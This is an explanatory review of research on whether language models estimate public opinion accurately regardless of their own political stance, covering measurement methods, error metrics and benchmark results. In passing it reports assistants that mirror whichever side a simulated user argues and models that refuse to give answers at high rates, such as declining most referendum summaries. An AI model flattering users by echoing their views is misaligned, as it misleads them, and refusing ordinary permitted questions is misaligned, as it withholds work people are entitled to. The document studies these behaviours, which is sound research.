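# Whether language models can estimate public opinion accurately whatever stance they take themselves

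## The difference between reporting public opinion and taking a side

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask them about politics and morals, and also about what other people think. Researchers use them to try out survey questions before paying for human respondents. Developers train most assistants to keep out of political arguments. This raises the questions of whether a model can report public opinion accurately when it declines to take a side or when it takes one, and whether the training that shapes its own answers makes its reports less accurate.

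### Three requests about one survey question

The polling company Gallup has tracked American opinion on capital punishment since 1936. *Death Penalty* (Gallup, 2006), a page of long-running poll results, gives the question as "Are you in favor of the death penalty for a person convicted of murder?" Miller (2026) reported the latest result in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*. Gallup polled 1,200 US adults between 1 and 19 October 2026 and found 49 percent in favour and 45 percent against. Support was 73 percent among Republicans and 28 percent among Democrats.

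A language model's stance is the position it expresses, or declines to express, when someone asks for its own view on a question. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, give the example of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, which replied that the death penalty shouldn't exist. Newer assistants are more guarded, though how guarded depends on how one asks. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, told nine models to pick one of two positions on contested American issues. In 222 of 575 pairings of a model with an issue, at least 95 percent of the answers fell on the same side. Claude Opus 4 often refused to choose, including 83.3 percent of the time on gun control. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, object to forced choices because a model that would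 tell a real user it has no opinion must pick an option anyway, which is then recorded as its preference. They instead ran five-turn conversations with 13 assistants, many of which came to mirror whichever side the simulated user argued. A stance therefore depends on the situation as well as the model.

A user can also tell the model to answer as a Republican voter, which produces a persona answer. A single persona answer is hard to call wrong, because 73 percent of Republicans would say yes and the rest would not. Researchers therefore pool many persona answers so that they can compare the share of yeses with the 73 percent.

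The user can also ask what share of US adults are in favour. The reply is a population estimate, and one reply is enough to check it. The correct figure is 49 percent, so a model that answers 70 percent is wrong by 21 points.

The check works only if the question names a population, a wording and a date. Support for the death penalty was 80 percent in 1994 and three points higher in 2025 than it is now, so a model whose training text ends in 2025 may correctly report last year's figure. Gallup has a second wording, which asks people to choose between the death penalty and life imprisonment with no chance of parole, and the two wordings may produce different splits. The survey is also an estimate, since a random sample of 1,200 people has a margin of error of about three points either way. The answer is still a matter of fact, and although a two-point gap between the model's figure and the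 survey's is within the margin of error, a twenty-point gap is strong evidence that the model is wrong.

No one can use a poll in the same way to check whether Sparrow's reply was right, but outsiders can check whether a stance follows the developer's policy. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks them to give context without taking a stance on moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal. It makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, so a model asked whether slavery should be legal should state clearly that slavery is wrong. People will still disagree about euthanasia whether or not a reply follows this policy.

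### Accuracy and neutrality can come apart

Suppose a user in December 2026 asks an assistant whether the death penalty is right and how many Americans support it. The invented replies below cover the four combinations.

| | Estimate close to the survey | Estimate far from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral stance | "I don't take sides on this. US adults are almost evenly split: about 49 percent in favour, 45 percent against." | "I don't take sides on this. About 80 percent of US adults are in favour." |
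| Partisan stance | "The state should not execute anyone. Still, about 49 percent of US adults are in favour and 45 percent against." | "The state should not execute anyone, and about 70 percent of US adults agree." |

The neutral reply's figure of 80 percent is more than thirty years out of date, and the user couldn't tell that from its polite tone. The partisan reply with the correct figures resembles the work of a campaign pollster, who wants one side to win and can help that side only by getting the numbers right.

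The error in the last reply leans towards the model's own side, which makes it stance-related. Partisan models can also err in other directions. An abolitionist model that gave the old figure of 80 percent would be just as far from the truth, but nothing would suggest that its stance was involved. To attribute an error to a model's stance, a researcher has to know the error's direction as well as its size.

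The death penalty is an awkward test because the public is split about evenly on it. A model with a habit of presenting both sides evenly might report "about half and half" on every question, and on this one it would look well informed. The habit would show up on questions where opinion is lopsided, such as support among Republicans, which the model would underestimate by 23 points.

Developers say they want models to be both neutral and accurate. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) asks the model to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to maintain factual accuracy on any topic. OpenAI's document contains an example close to a population estimate, in which a user wants average scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, by ethnicity and parental education. The document marks a reply with the figures as correct and a refusal as a violation, so under this policy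 the sensitivity of a subject does not justify withholding a statistic.

The same document shows that a one-line instruction can change a model's stance without changing the underlying model. When asked whether it believes in affirmative action, the model may reply that it has no opinion. But if a developer building on the model has told it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the correct reply begins with "No".

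Accuracy and neutrality are therefore separate in principle, but they could still be linked in practice. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views (the false consensus effect), and a model trained on human writing might do something similar. Training for neutrality could also do harm if it taught a model to avoid giving numbers or to make its estimates too even. Experiments are needed to settle both points.

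### How a base model becomes an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The result, called a base model, can continue Gallup's question in any way a document might, with a yes, a no, another survey question or a paragraph of news. One sample reply in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) is a stray block of computer data. A base model has no settled stance of the sort an assistant has, because people on every side of the argument wrote the text it learned from.

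Everything after that is post-training. In instruction tuning, often called supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. In preference training, people compare replies, and developers adjust the model towards the ones they rate higher. Often a second model, trained to predict those ratings, does most of the scoring. The aim is to produce replies that people find helpful and correct. Safety tuning aims to make the model refuse harmful requests, be cautious and stay neutral on political subjects.

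Safety tuning is rarely a separate step that a researcher could remove. Anthropic, for example, says that since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, to bring Claude's replies closer to a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also says it uses Claude's constitution, a public document on the behaviour it intends, at various stages of training, and that Claude constructs some of its own training data from it. The same training therefore produces both neutrality and helpfulness. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant measures the combined effect of all the training between them, so the comparison alone cannot show that safety tuning caused a difference.

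A system prompt, the set of instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, also shapes stance and involves no training. Anthropic reports that it can substantially affect political replies. The company adds its own system prompt to conversations on its website, so researchers who access the model another way may be testing something slightly different from what the public uses.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

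Papers on this subject often call a model "well calibrated", a term with two meanings. Here it refers to distributional calibration, which means that the shares a model gives for each answer match the shares in a survey. In research on uncertainty, a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the claims it makes with 80 percent confidence are true.

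Shares of public opinion and levels of confidence are easy to confuse because both can be given as percentages. In "49 percent of US adults are in favour", the percentage is the share of people who hold a view. In "I am 90 percent sure that fewer than half are in favour", it is the speaker's confidence in a claim, and scoring that claim requires knowing only whether support is below half, not whether it is 49 percent or 12. A model could also estimate support at 65 percent and add that it is very unsure. If its unsure guesses are wrong about as often as the hedge implies, its confidence is well calibrated, but the user still has a poor idea of what Americans think.

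### Answer probabilities as "opinions"

The early research did not keep stance and estimate apart. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and gave them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all of them long since superseded. They did not read a written reply. They took the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter as the next piece of text. If $l_i$ is the logarithm of that probability for option $i$, the model's share for the option is

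$$\frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options except refusal. Santurkar and colleagues called the resulting set of shares the model's "opinion distribution" and compared it with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. A footnote adds that they do not think models have opinions of their own; the models reflect those of the people involved in making them.

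Suppose a model is asked about the death penalty and puts 95 percent of its probability on the letter for "oppose". Post-training may have given it a firm stance against the death penalty, it may have wrongly learned that nearly all Americans are opposed, or it may be treating the question as an exam item with one correct letter. Its score against the survey is equally bad in each case. The probabilities from a base model, which only continues documents, are closer to a forecast of how an unknown respondent would answer, while those from an assistant are closer to a stance. So a drop in the score from base model to assistant could mean that knowledge was lost, or only that the same measurement now captures something different.

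Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer as members of particular groups, but they still read the answer letters. Asking a model directly for the percentages removes much of the ambiguity. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, and they illustrate the difference between the two methods with a biased coin. They told a model the exact odds of heads and had it simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the odds in the prompt, but the odds it wrote out as text were close to them.

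In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) call the percentages a model writes its "knowledge distribution" and the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters its "behavior distribution". They asked three open models to predict the answers of particular national groups. The most likely answer differed between the two distributions on 37 percent of questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Some of those differences may be slight, since a small shift can change the most likely answer when a question is evenly split.

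### Distributional pluralism

Some researchers want a model's own answers to match the public's. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if, for any prompt, it is as likely to give a certain response as the reference population is. If such a model were asked Gallup's question in a hundred new conversations, with US adults as the reference population, it would say yes about 49 times and no about 45 times. Researchers who want a model to stand in for survey respondents need this behaviour.

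A public assistant that voiced opinions in proportion to how many people hold them would tell one user that the death penalty is just and another that it is barbaric, and both replies would break a policy of neutrality. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such variation is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also point out that such a model would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that someone must first decide whose opinions a general-purpose assistant should match.

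A model can report public opinion accurately without varying its replies. If 49 percent of the public are in favour and 45 percent against, a model that gives those figures in all hundred conversations is right every time. Each reply states the spread of opinion, whereas under distributional pluralism the spread appears in the differences between replies. Sorensen and colleagues present initial findings that standard post-training reduces distributional pluralism. That reduction does not by itself show that assistants estimate public opinion less accurately than base models do.

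Lake and colleagues give a reason to doubt that losing variety means losing information. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, five times each, to the base and chat versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The base version mostly answered yes or no. The chat version presented both sides much more often, and it was more consistent from one attempt to the next. This is a move towards what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, in which a single reply covers every reasonable view. They also describe steerable pluralism, in which a model takes on a particular perspective on request. The experiment used small models that are now old, and it did not ask them to estimate what share of people would give each answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still sorts the field by Sorensen and colleagues' three kinds of pluralism.

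Covering both sides of an issue is also different from estimating how many people hold each view. A reply can give two positions equal space even when nine in ten people hold one of them, and Sorensen and colleagues list this kind of false balance among the dangers of Overton pluralism. As one remedy, they suggest including the level of support for each view, though they add that the models of early 2024 struggled to do so.

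## How population estimates and stance are measured

Researchers use four main methods to get a model's share for each possible answer, and each method rests on different assumptions. Stance is harder to measure because many models decline to give one, and researchers disagree about how strongly prompts should press for an answer.

### Four ways to get shares from a model

The quickest way to measure a model's answer distribution is to read its token probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues did, because a single query gives a share for every answer letter. This method assumes that the model's reply would begin with the letter and that the order of the options makes no difference. But an assistant may begin with "My answer is", in which case the first token doesn't contain the answer. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) reversed the options and replaced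 the letters with full answers to see whether a model still predicted the same answer for the same person. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models they tested, token probabilities scored 0.27, while a method that restricted the model to writing a valid answer scored 0.74.

Even when a model's probabilities for the answer letters are reliable, using them to estimate public opinion means treating each one as the share of people who would choose that answer. This suits a base model better than an assistant.

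Pooling persona answers takes many more queries. Ahnert and colleagues described each of 4,270 respondents to a 2016 US election survey, had the model predict that person's vote, and averaged the predictions within groups such as women or the residents of a state. They told the model to act as a political scientist making a forecast, whereas other researchers tell it to act as the respondent. Pooling works only if the model's answers vary as much as people's real answers do. Suppose 70 percent of rural Democrats favour a policy. A model that gives the likeliest answer for each of them will put support at 100 percent.

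Researchers try to restore variety in a model's replies by raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words appear more often. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, raised it for their post-trained models, but the replies were still far more alike than those of base models. The models replied in free text, as if to an interviewer, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. This method avoids errors caused by the order of the answer options but adds sorting errors. The sorting model's agreement with a human expert was 0.66, on a scale similar to Fleiss's kappa.

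Meister and colleagues also had models write 30 sampled answers in one reply, as a string of letters such as ABBBAABD. The model has to keep the proportions of answers right as it writes, and the sample is so small that even 30 random draws from the true distribution differ from it by 0.115 on average, measured by the total variation distance defined below.

A verbalized distribution is the most direct of the four, because the model writes out the percentages itself ("A: 25%, B: 20%" and so on). It doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, so it works with any assistant. It relies on the model treating the request as factual and being able to turn what it learned from text into sensible percentages. Those percentages need not match the answers the model would give if asked to play a respondent.

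For post-trained models, verbalized distributions usually come closest to survey results. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made from 20 datasets of human answers, therefore uses them for post-trained models and token probabilities for base models. Each kind of model is tested with the method that suits it best, but differences between the two kinds may then reflect the method as well as the model.

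### Two distances and a score

Let $P_i$ be the share of people in the survey who chose answer $i$, and $Q_i$ the model's estimate of it. The total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i-Q_i|$$

An estimate's error is the share of people who would have to be moved to a different answer for the estimate to match the survey result. How far they move makes no difference, so mistaking "agree" for "neutral" counts as much as mistaking it for "disagree".

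The Wasserstein distance does count how far. For $n$ answers in order, the normalized version is

$$\mathrm{W}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\sum_{j\le k}P_j-\sum_{j\le k}Q_j\right|$$

The inner sums are running totals of the share who chose the first answer, then the first or second, and so on. Dividing by $n-1$ makes the largest possible distance 1, which occurs when everyone is at one end of the scale and the estimate puts them all at the other.

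Hu and colleagues turn total variation into a score by comparing the estimate with the uniform guess $U$, which gives every answer an equal share:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect estimate scores 100, the uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse than the uniform guess is negative.

Suppose that in a survey 50 percent agree with a statement, 20 percent are neutral and 30 percent disagree. Here are four estimates:

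| Estimate (agree/neutral/disagree) | Total variation | Normalized Wasserstein | Score on this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/20/20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 40 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 40 |
| 97/2/1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | −182 |
| Uniform guess | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first two estimates each put ten people in a hundred in the wrong place. The first moves them from "disagree" to "agree" and the second only to "neutral", so the second has half the Wasserstein distance. The third estimate puts everyone on "agree", which is the most common view, but it is still far worse than guessing equal shares. The same is true of real surveys. Meister and colleagues calculated that always putting 100 percent on the true top answer would give a total variation of about 0.71, against 0.36 for guessing equal shares.

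The uniform guess does as well as 60/20/20 on the Wasserstein distance, although it doesn't show which side is ahead. Whether a model appears to have learned anything can therefore depend on the measure. When Grief-Albert and colleagues pooled the answers of three base models, the pooled answers beat the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on the Wasserstein distance but only 11 of 21 on total variation.

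The score is undefined when opinion is split evenly among the answers, because the uniform guess is then perfect and the formula divides by zero. It can also mislead when the split is nearly even. If the survey result is 34/33/33 and a model estimates 36/32/32, the estimate is within two points on every answer but scores −200, because the uniform guess is even closer. Hu and colleagues avoid this by replacing the denominator with the average distance of the uniform guess over the whole dataset. If that average were 0.25, the same estimate would score 92. With this change, the uniform guess scores 0 on average over a dataset but not on each question, so a score on a single question means little.

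### Surveys as an imperfect answer key

A survey of 1,000 people typically has a three-point margin of error, so even a model that gave the exact national shares in the example above would be about 0.02 from the survey in total variation. The margin grows as the group shrinks. SimBench includes groups as small as 300 people from its large surveys (a margin of nearly six points) and 100 from some of its other datasets (nearly ten points). To account for this sampling error, Ahnert and colleagues repeatedly drew a third of a survey's respondents and estimated how closely a survey can be expected to match itself, which is as close as a model can reasonably be expected to get.

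Grief-Albert and colleagues, like many others, drop people who gave no answer and rescale the remaining percentages to total 100. This would turn Gallup's 49 and 45 percent on the death penalty into 52 and 48, so a model that correctly recalled the published 49 percent would be scored as three points off. Their survey also dates from 2019, while their models learned from text that runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the measured error may reflect real changes in opinion.

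A model may also have seen the poll result in training. A remembered figure is still useful to someone who wants to know what Americans think, but it gives a researcher little evidence of how the model would do on a question nobody has polled. It may also hide an effect of stance, since a model that can recall a number relies less on guessing. Ahnert and colleagues included the 2025 German federal election because most of their models' training data was older than the survey.

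Hu and colleagues argue that memorization is a small problem for SimBench because most of their data is in academic archives, in file formats that web scrapers read badly. They also note that the best models scored only about 60 on the American surveys that models were most likely to have seen. The argument about archives is stronger for narrow groups than for national results, because newspapers print national results. The scores show that the models hadn't memorized all the answers, but they may have memorized some.

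### Why Mongolia ranked second

A model that guesses a flat distribution scores well wherever opinion is evenly spread, so it can appear to understand a country it has learned little about. Liu and colleagues compared verbalized distributions from OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, with World Values Survey responses from 66 countries and regions. They scored alignment as 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance. Mongolia had the second-highest score, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text.

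The model scored 0.888 for Mongolia and 0.892 for the United States. A uniform guess, which assigns every option the same share of answers, scored 0.863 for Mongolia because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options. It scored 0.800 for the United States. The model therefore improved on the uniform guess by 0.025 for Mongolia and 0.092 for the United States.

This was the most extreme case among the six models tested. Mongolia ranked between 8th and 26th for the other five. Liu and colleagues also didn't tell the models which country to describe, so each model gave a single set of answers, which the researchers compared with those from every country. The ranking therefore shows which populations' answers are closest to the model's default answers, not what the model would say about Mongolians if asked.

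The problem is likely to recur, because verbalized distributions tend to be too flat. On an entropy scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split), human answers averaged 0.77, while the percentages written by three open models averaged between 0.83 and 0.87. Any result reported as a raw distance should therefore be shown with the uniform baseline.

### A check that needs no survey

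Some errors in a model's estimates can be found without human data. For example, its estimate for men and women together has to lie between its estimates for each. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, built a test on this rule. They had models rate how harmful various claims might be to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as the average person. If men's average rating is 2 out of 6 and women's is 4, an overall average of 5 is impossible whatever the proportion of men to women.

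Their weak test checks only that the average lies between the two. The strong test is based on the equation

$$\mu_{\text{avg}} = q\,\mu_{\text{men}} + (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{women}}$$

and requires a single value of $q$, the proportion of men, to fit all the claims on a topic. Otherwise the "average person" would belong to a mostly male population for one claim and a mostly female one for the next.

Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed the weak test when it required coherent averages on 80 percent of claims, and only 2 passed when it required 90 percent. On the strong test, 19 passed. The models included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. They answered as personas, so verbalized estimates from the same models might be more coherent. The test is also harsh when men and women nearly agree, because the average must then fall within a tiny gap.

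Passing proves little, since a model that gave the uniform guess for every group would be perfectly coherent. In an earlier version of the paper, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) call an average that lies between the groups "statistically neutral", which they distinguish from impartial. The term can mislead here, because an average that exactly matches the men's opinion counts as neutral in this sense.

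### Measuring stance

The most common instrument is a questionnaire with a fixed set of answers. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier papers that had given this test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

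Röttger and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 without forcing them to choose an answer. Four never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. So the forced answers describe something these models seldom did on their own. The answers also changed with trivial rewording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view", and it contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions.

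Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also give unstable results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the same test to eight open models in 14 languages and found that a single run was an unreliable guide to a model's position. The language, instructions and answer format each changed the result for most models. There is also no simple way to correct for the effect of forcing models to choose an option. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one team that found models' choices were close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, and another that found cultural leanings grew stronger when models could answer freely.

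Some apparent stances only reflect a model's tendency to agree. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by asking each question in two opposed forms, such as whether men and women should have the same rights and whether men should have more. A model that answers yes to both has no detectable position.

A model's tendency to say no can also distort measurements of its stance. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and told them to vote. Grok 4.20 voted yes on three of the 48. It rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, so a researcher who looked only at the progressive proposals would have placed it firmly on the right, and one who looked only at the conservative proposals would have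 placed it firmly on the left.

Barmettler also gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and they generally agreed most with left-wing parties. In the referendums, the leading models agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. Part of the difference may come from the answer format, which was a four-point scale in the questionnaire and yes or no in the referendums. The referendum prompts also included the date of each vote. GPT-5.4 sided with the actual result in 47 of the 48 votes, either because it had centrist preferences or because it remembered the results. If it remembered them, the questions measured its knowledge of public opinion rather than its own stance.

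Open-ended replies are closer to what users see, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses them alongside a five-point scale. Researchers then have to judge which side each reply favours, and they often use another language model, which has errors or leanings of its own. Another reason for caution, given by Meister and colleagues, is that nobody has settled how users typically raise such subjects, so researchers have to choose the prompts themselves.

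In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) score each answer from −1 to 1 according to which side it takes, and offer "Refused" as an option on every question. To measure how opinionated a model is, they average the absolute values of the scores, counting refusals as 0. If they kept the signs, a model that took an extreme position on every question, half of them on each side, would average out as neutral.

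Counting refusals as 0 is reasonable when a model refuses both sides equally often, but less so when it argues one side and refuses to argue the other. A single refusal rate would not show the difference. In the Swiss study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the short German summaries, so Barmettler left it out of the referendum results.

Another approach is to ask people on both sides of an issue how much they approve of a reply, which gives two approval scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) first discard any reply that could be improved for one side without losing approval from the other. They then define the neutral reply as the remaining one with the smallest gap $|s_1-s_2|$. The first step excludes replies that both sides dislike equally, such as an unhelpful refusal.

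The test involved 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, and used questions people had posted on Reddit. Approval was scored from 0 to 1. GPT 5.4's ordinary replies averaged 0.72 from the more liberal side and 0.60 from the more conservative side, while Claude Opus 4.6's averaged 0.70 and 0.64. Grok 4.1's averages were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.60, but on nearly every issue some other reply raised one side's approval without lowering the other's. When GPT 5.4 was told to write one short paragraph for each side, its replies scored 0.69 and 0.68 and were the most neutral of those available on 60 percent of issues.

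One advantage of this definition is that it doesn't depend on where a researcher thinks the political centre is. But it measures how Americans react to replies, and a reply could please both sides while giving a wrong figure for public opinion. It also counts the two sides equally however many people belong to each, so a reply's neutrality doesn't depend on the group sizes that a population estimate has to get right.

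### Asking the same questions both ways

Testing whether stance affects estimates requires measuring both on the same questions. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds psychology experiments for language models, includes a 1977 study by Ross and colleagues that did this with people to study the false consensus effect. Students at Stanford read about a situation, such as being asked to wear a sandwich board, said what they would do, and estimated what percentage of their peers would do the same. Students who made a given choice thought it was more common than did students who made the other choice.

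That comparison works without knowing the true percentage, because there were students on both sides. A single model usually has one stance on a question, if it has any, so the survey has to supply the comparison. For each yes-or-no question, let $h_i$ be the percentage of yeses in the survey and $m_i$ the model's estimate. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the model's own answer is yes, −1 if it is no and 0 if it takes no side. The average lean is

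$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i\,(m_i-h_i)$$

A positive $L$ means that the model overestimates support for its own side. Here are two invented models that hold the same opinions:

| Question | Stance of both models | Survey: yes | Model A's estimate | Model B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 55% | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | No | 62% | 58% | 66% |
| 3 | No | 35% | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | Yes | 48% | 52% | 44% |

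Models A and B are both off by four points on every question, a total variation distance of 0.04, which would be an excellent result for any current model. Their signed errors also add up to zero in both cases, so neither measure distinguishes them. But model A's errors all favour its own side, so its lean is 4 points, the most possible with errors of this size. Model B's errors favour its own side twice and the other side twice, so its lean is zero.

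Four questions are too few to show whether a model's errors are related to its stance. If they were unrelated, all four errors would still lean toward the model's side one time in sixteen. With twenty unrelated questions, the chance of all the errors doing so is about one in a million. Asking for the stance and the estimate in separate conversations is also safer, because the first answer then can't influence the second.

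A positive lean can have causes other than the model's stance. The most likely is flatness, a tendency to give estimates too close to 50 percent. Suppose 80 percent of people support a policy, and a model that opposes it cautiously estimates support at 65 percent. The error favours the model's side by 15 points, but an equally cautious model with no opinion would make the same error. A test can separate the two causes by including roughly equal numbers of questions where the model agrees with the majority and where it agrees with the minority. Flatness pushes estimates away from the model's side in the first group and towards it in the second, whereas an effect of stance would push them towards the model's side in both.

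Old data can also make a model seem to exaggerate the popularity of its own view. This happens, for example, if a model favours the death penalty and reports last year's figure for public support, which was higher than the current one.

This method works poorly for models that decline to take sides, because $d_i$ is then 0 and the question drops out of the analysis. A researcher could use the approval ratings instead. GPT 5.4's ordinary replies got higher approval ratings from liberals, so the researcher could check whether its estimates also overstate the liberal share.

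If a model's stance and its population estimates are correlated, the hardest explanation to exclude is that both come from the same training text. If one side wrote more of that text, the model could adopt that side's opinions and also overestimate how many people hold them, without either causing the other. Testing whether stance affects the estimate requires changing only the stance and checking whether the estimate changes.

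## How accurate the estimates are when checked against surveys

Models can make large errors for reasons other than their stance, and researchers have to separate these from any effect of stance. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, asked a commercial model called Jev what share of Americans in a 2017 Pew survey thought men and women were similar in their workplace abilities. Its estimate was within two percentage points of the survey's figure, but it was off by 23.5 points on a matching question about parenting from the same survey.

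### Scores on SimBench

Hu and colleagues ran the broadest check, giving SimBench to 45 models. The benchmark has 7,167 questions about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people in one age band or of one religion. The human answers come from more than 130 countries. The researchers told each model that it was a group of people with shared characteristics, then asked what percentage of the group would choose each option. The models therefore gave population estimates, although the prompt was partly worded like a persona prompt.

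Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored highest at 40.8 out of 100, so its average error was about three-fifths that of the uniform guess. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess, including OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a small assistant that scored −21.4.

The overall score understates how well the models do on opinion polls, because many of SimBench's questions don't ask for opinions. In some of its datasets, people chose between gambles, solved puzzles or rated jokes. The leading models did best on ordinary surveys of opinions and attitudes and worse on choices, such as what to do in a moral dilemma. Even the best models were often less accurate than the uniform guess on three datasets, which cover belief in conspiracy theories, Machiavellian attitudes (a readiness to manipulate other people) and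 how funny people find certain jokes.

Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training may stop models from representing attitudes that developers discourage. If so, the training that shapes a model's stance also makes some of its estimates less accurate. But GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, where this effect should have lowered the score, and developers have little reason to discourage most of the jokes in these datasets. Low scores alone can't show whether post-training makes estimates less accurate without a comparison of the same model before and after it.

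Estimates for particular groups were less accurate than estimates for the general population. Hu and colleagues found that, on the same question, models scored an average of 9.9 points lower for groups defined by how religious people are than for the general population. The average drop was 5.0 points for political groups and 4.8 for groups defined by religious affiliation, but only 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for gender groups. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drops are probably smaller on ordinary questions.

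If a model's own stance interfered with its estimates, it would presumably do so for political groups. The SimBench score can't show whether this happened because it doesn't reflect the direction of errors.

### Larger and newer models

Within a family of models, larger versions generally scored higher on SimBench, and each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects (0.94), and much less strongly with scores in competition mathematics (0.48). With so few models, the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern is what one would expect if estimating opinion depends mainly on how much a model knows about people.

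Extra reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned before answering, while o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it switched from low to high reasoning effort. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by 1.4 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads models to treat people as more rational than they are. A simpler possibility is that the estimates depend on the information a model already has about how opinion divides, and longer reasoning adds none.

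The newest models in these results date from spring 2025, and tests that include GPT-5, released in August 2025, found small gains or none. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) uses 30 tests to measure how well twelve models reproduce what people think and do about computer security. Versions of GPT-5 average 59.9 on its quality score and versions of GPT-4.1 average 57.0, a gap that is often within the margin of error. The smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61.0 and the full GPT-4.1 only 50.4, so the link SimBench found between size and accuracy may not hold for every subject.

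The polling company Verasight compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 US adults. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that switching to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and adding information about each respondent did not reliably improve accuracy. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. None of these comparisons includes a model newer than GPT-5, and models have become much more capable since then. Today's models may do considerably better than SimBench's top score of 40.8, which reflects the state of models in early 2025.

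### Average ratings of everyday behaviour

Models appear much more accurate when they estimate an average. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as reading in church or laughing at a job interview. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked models to estimate each scenario's average rating.

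GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than the ratings of any of the 555 people were. People could give only whole numbers, but the model still beat 553 of them when its estimates were rounded to whole numbers. In a second round in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 percent of the people, GPT-5 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 percent.

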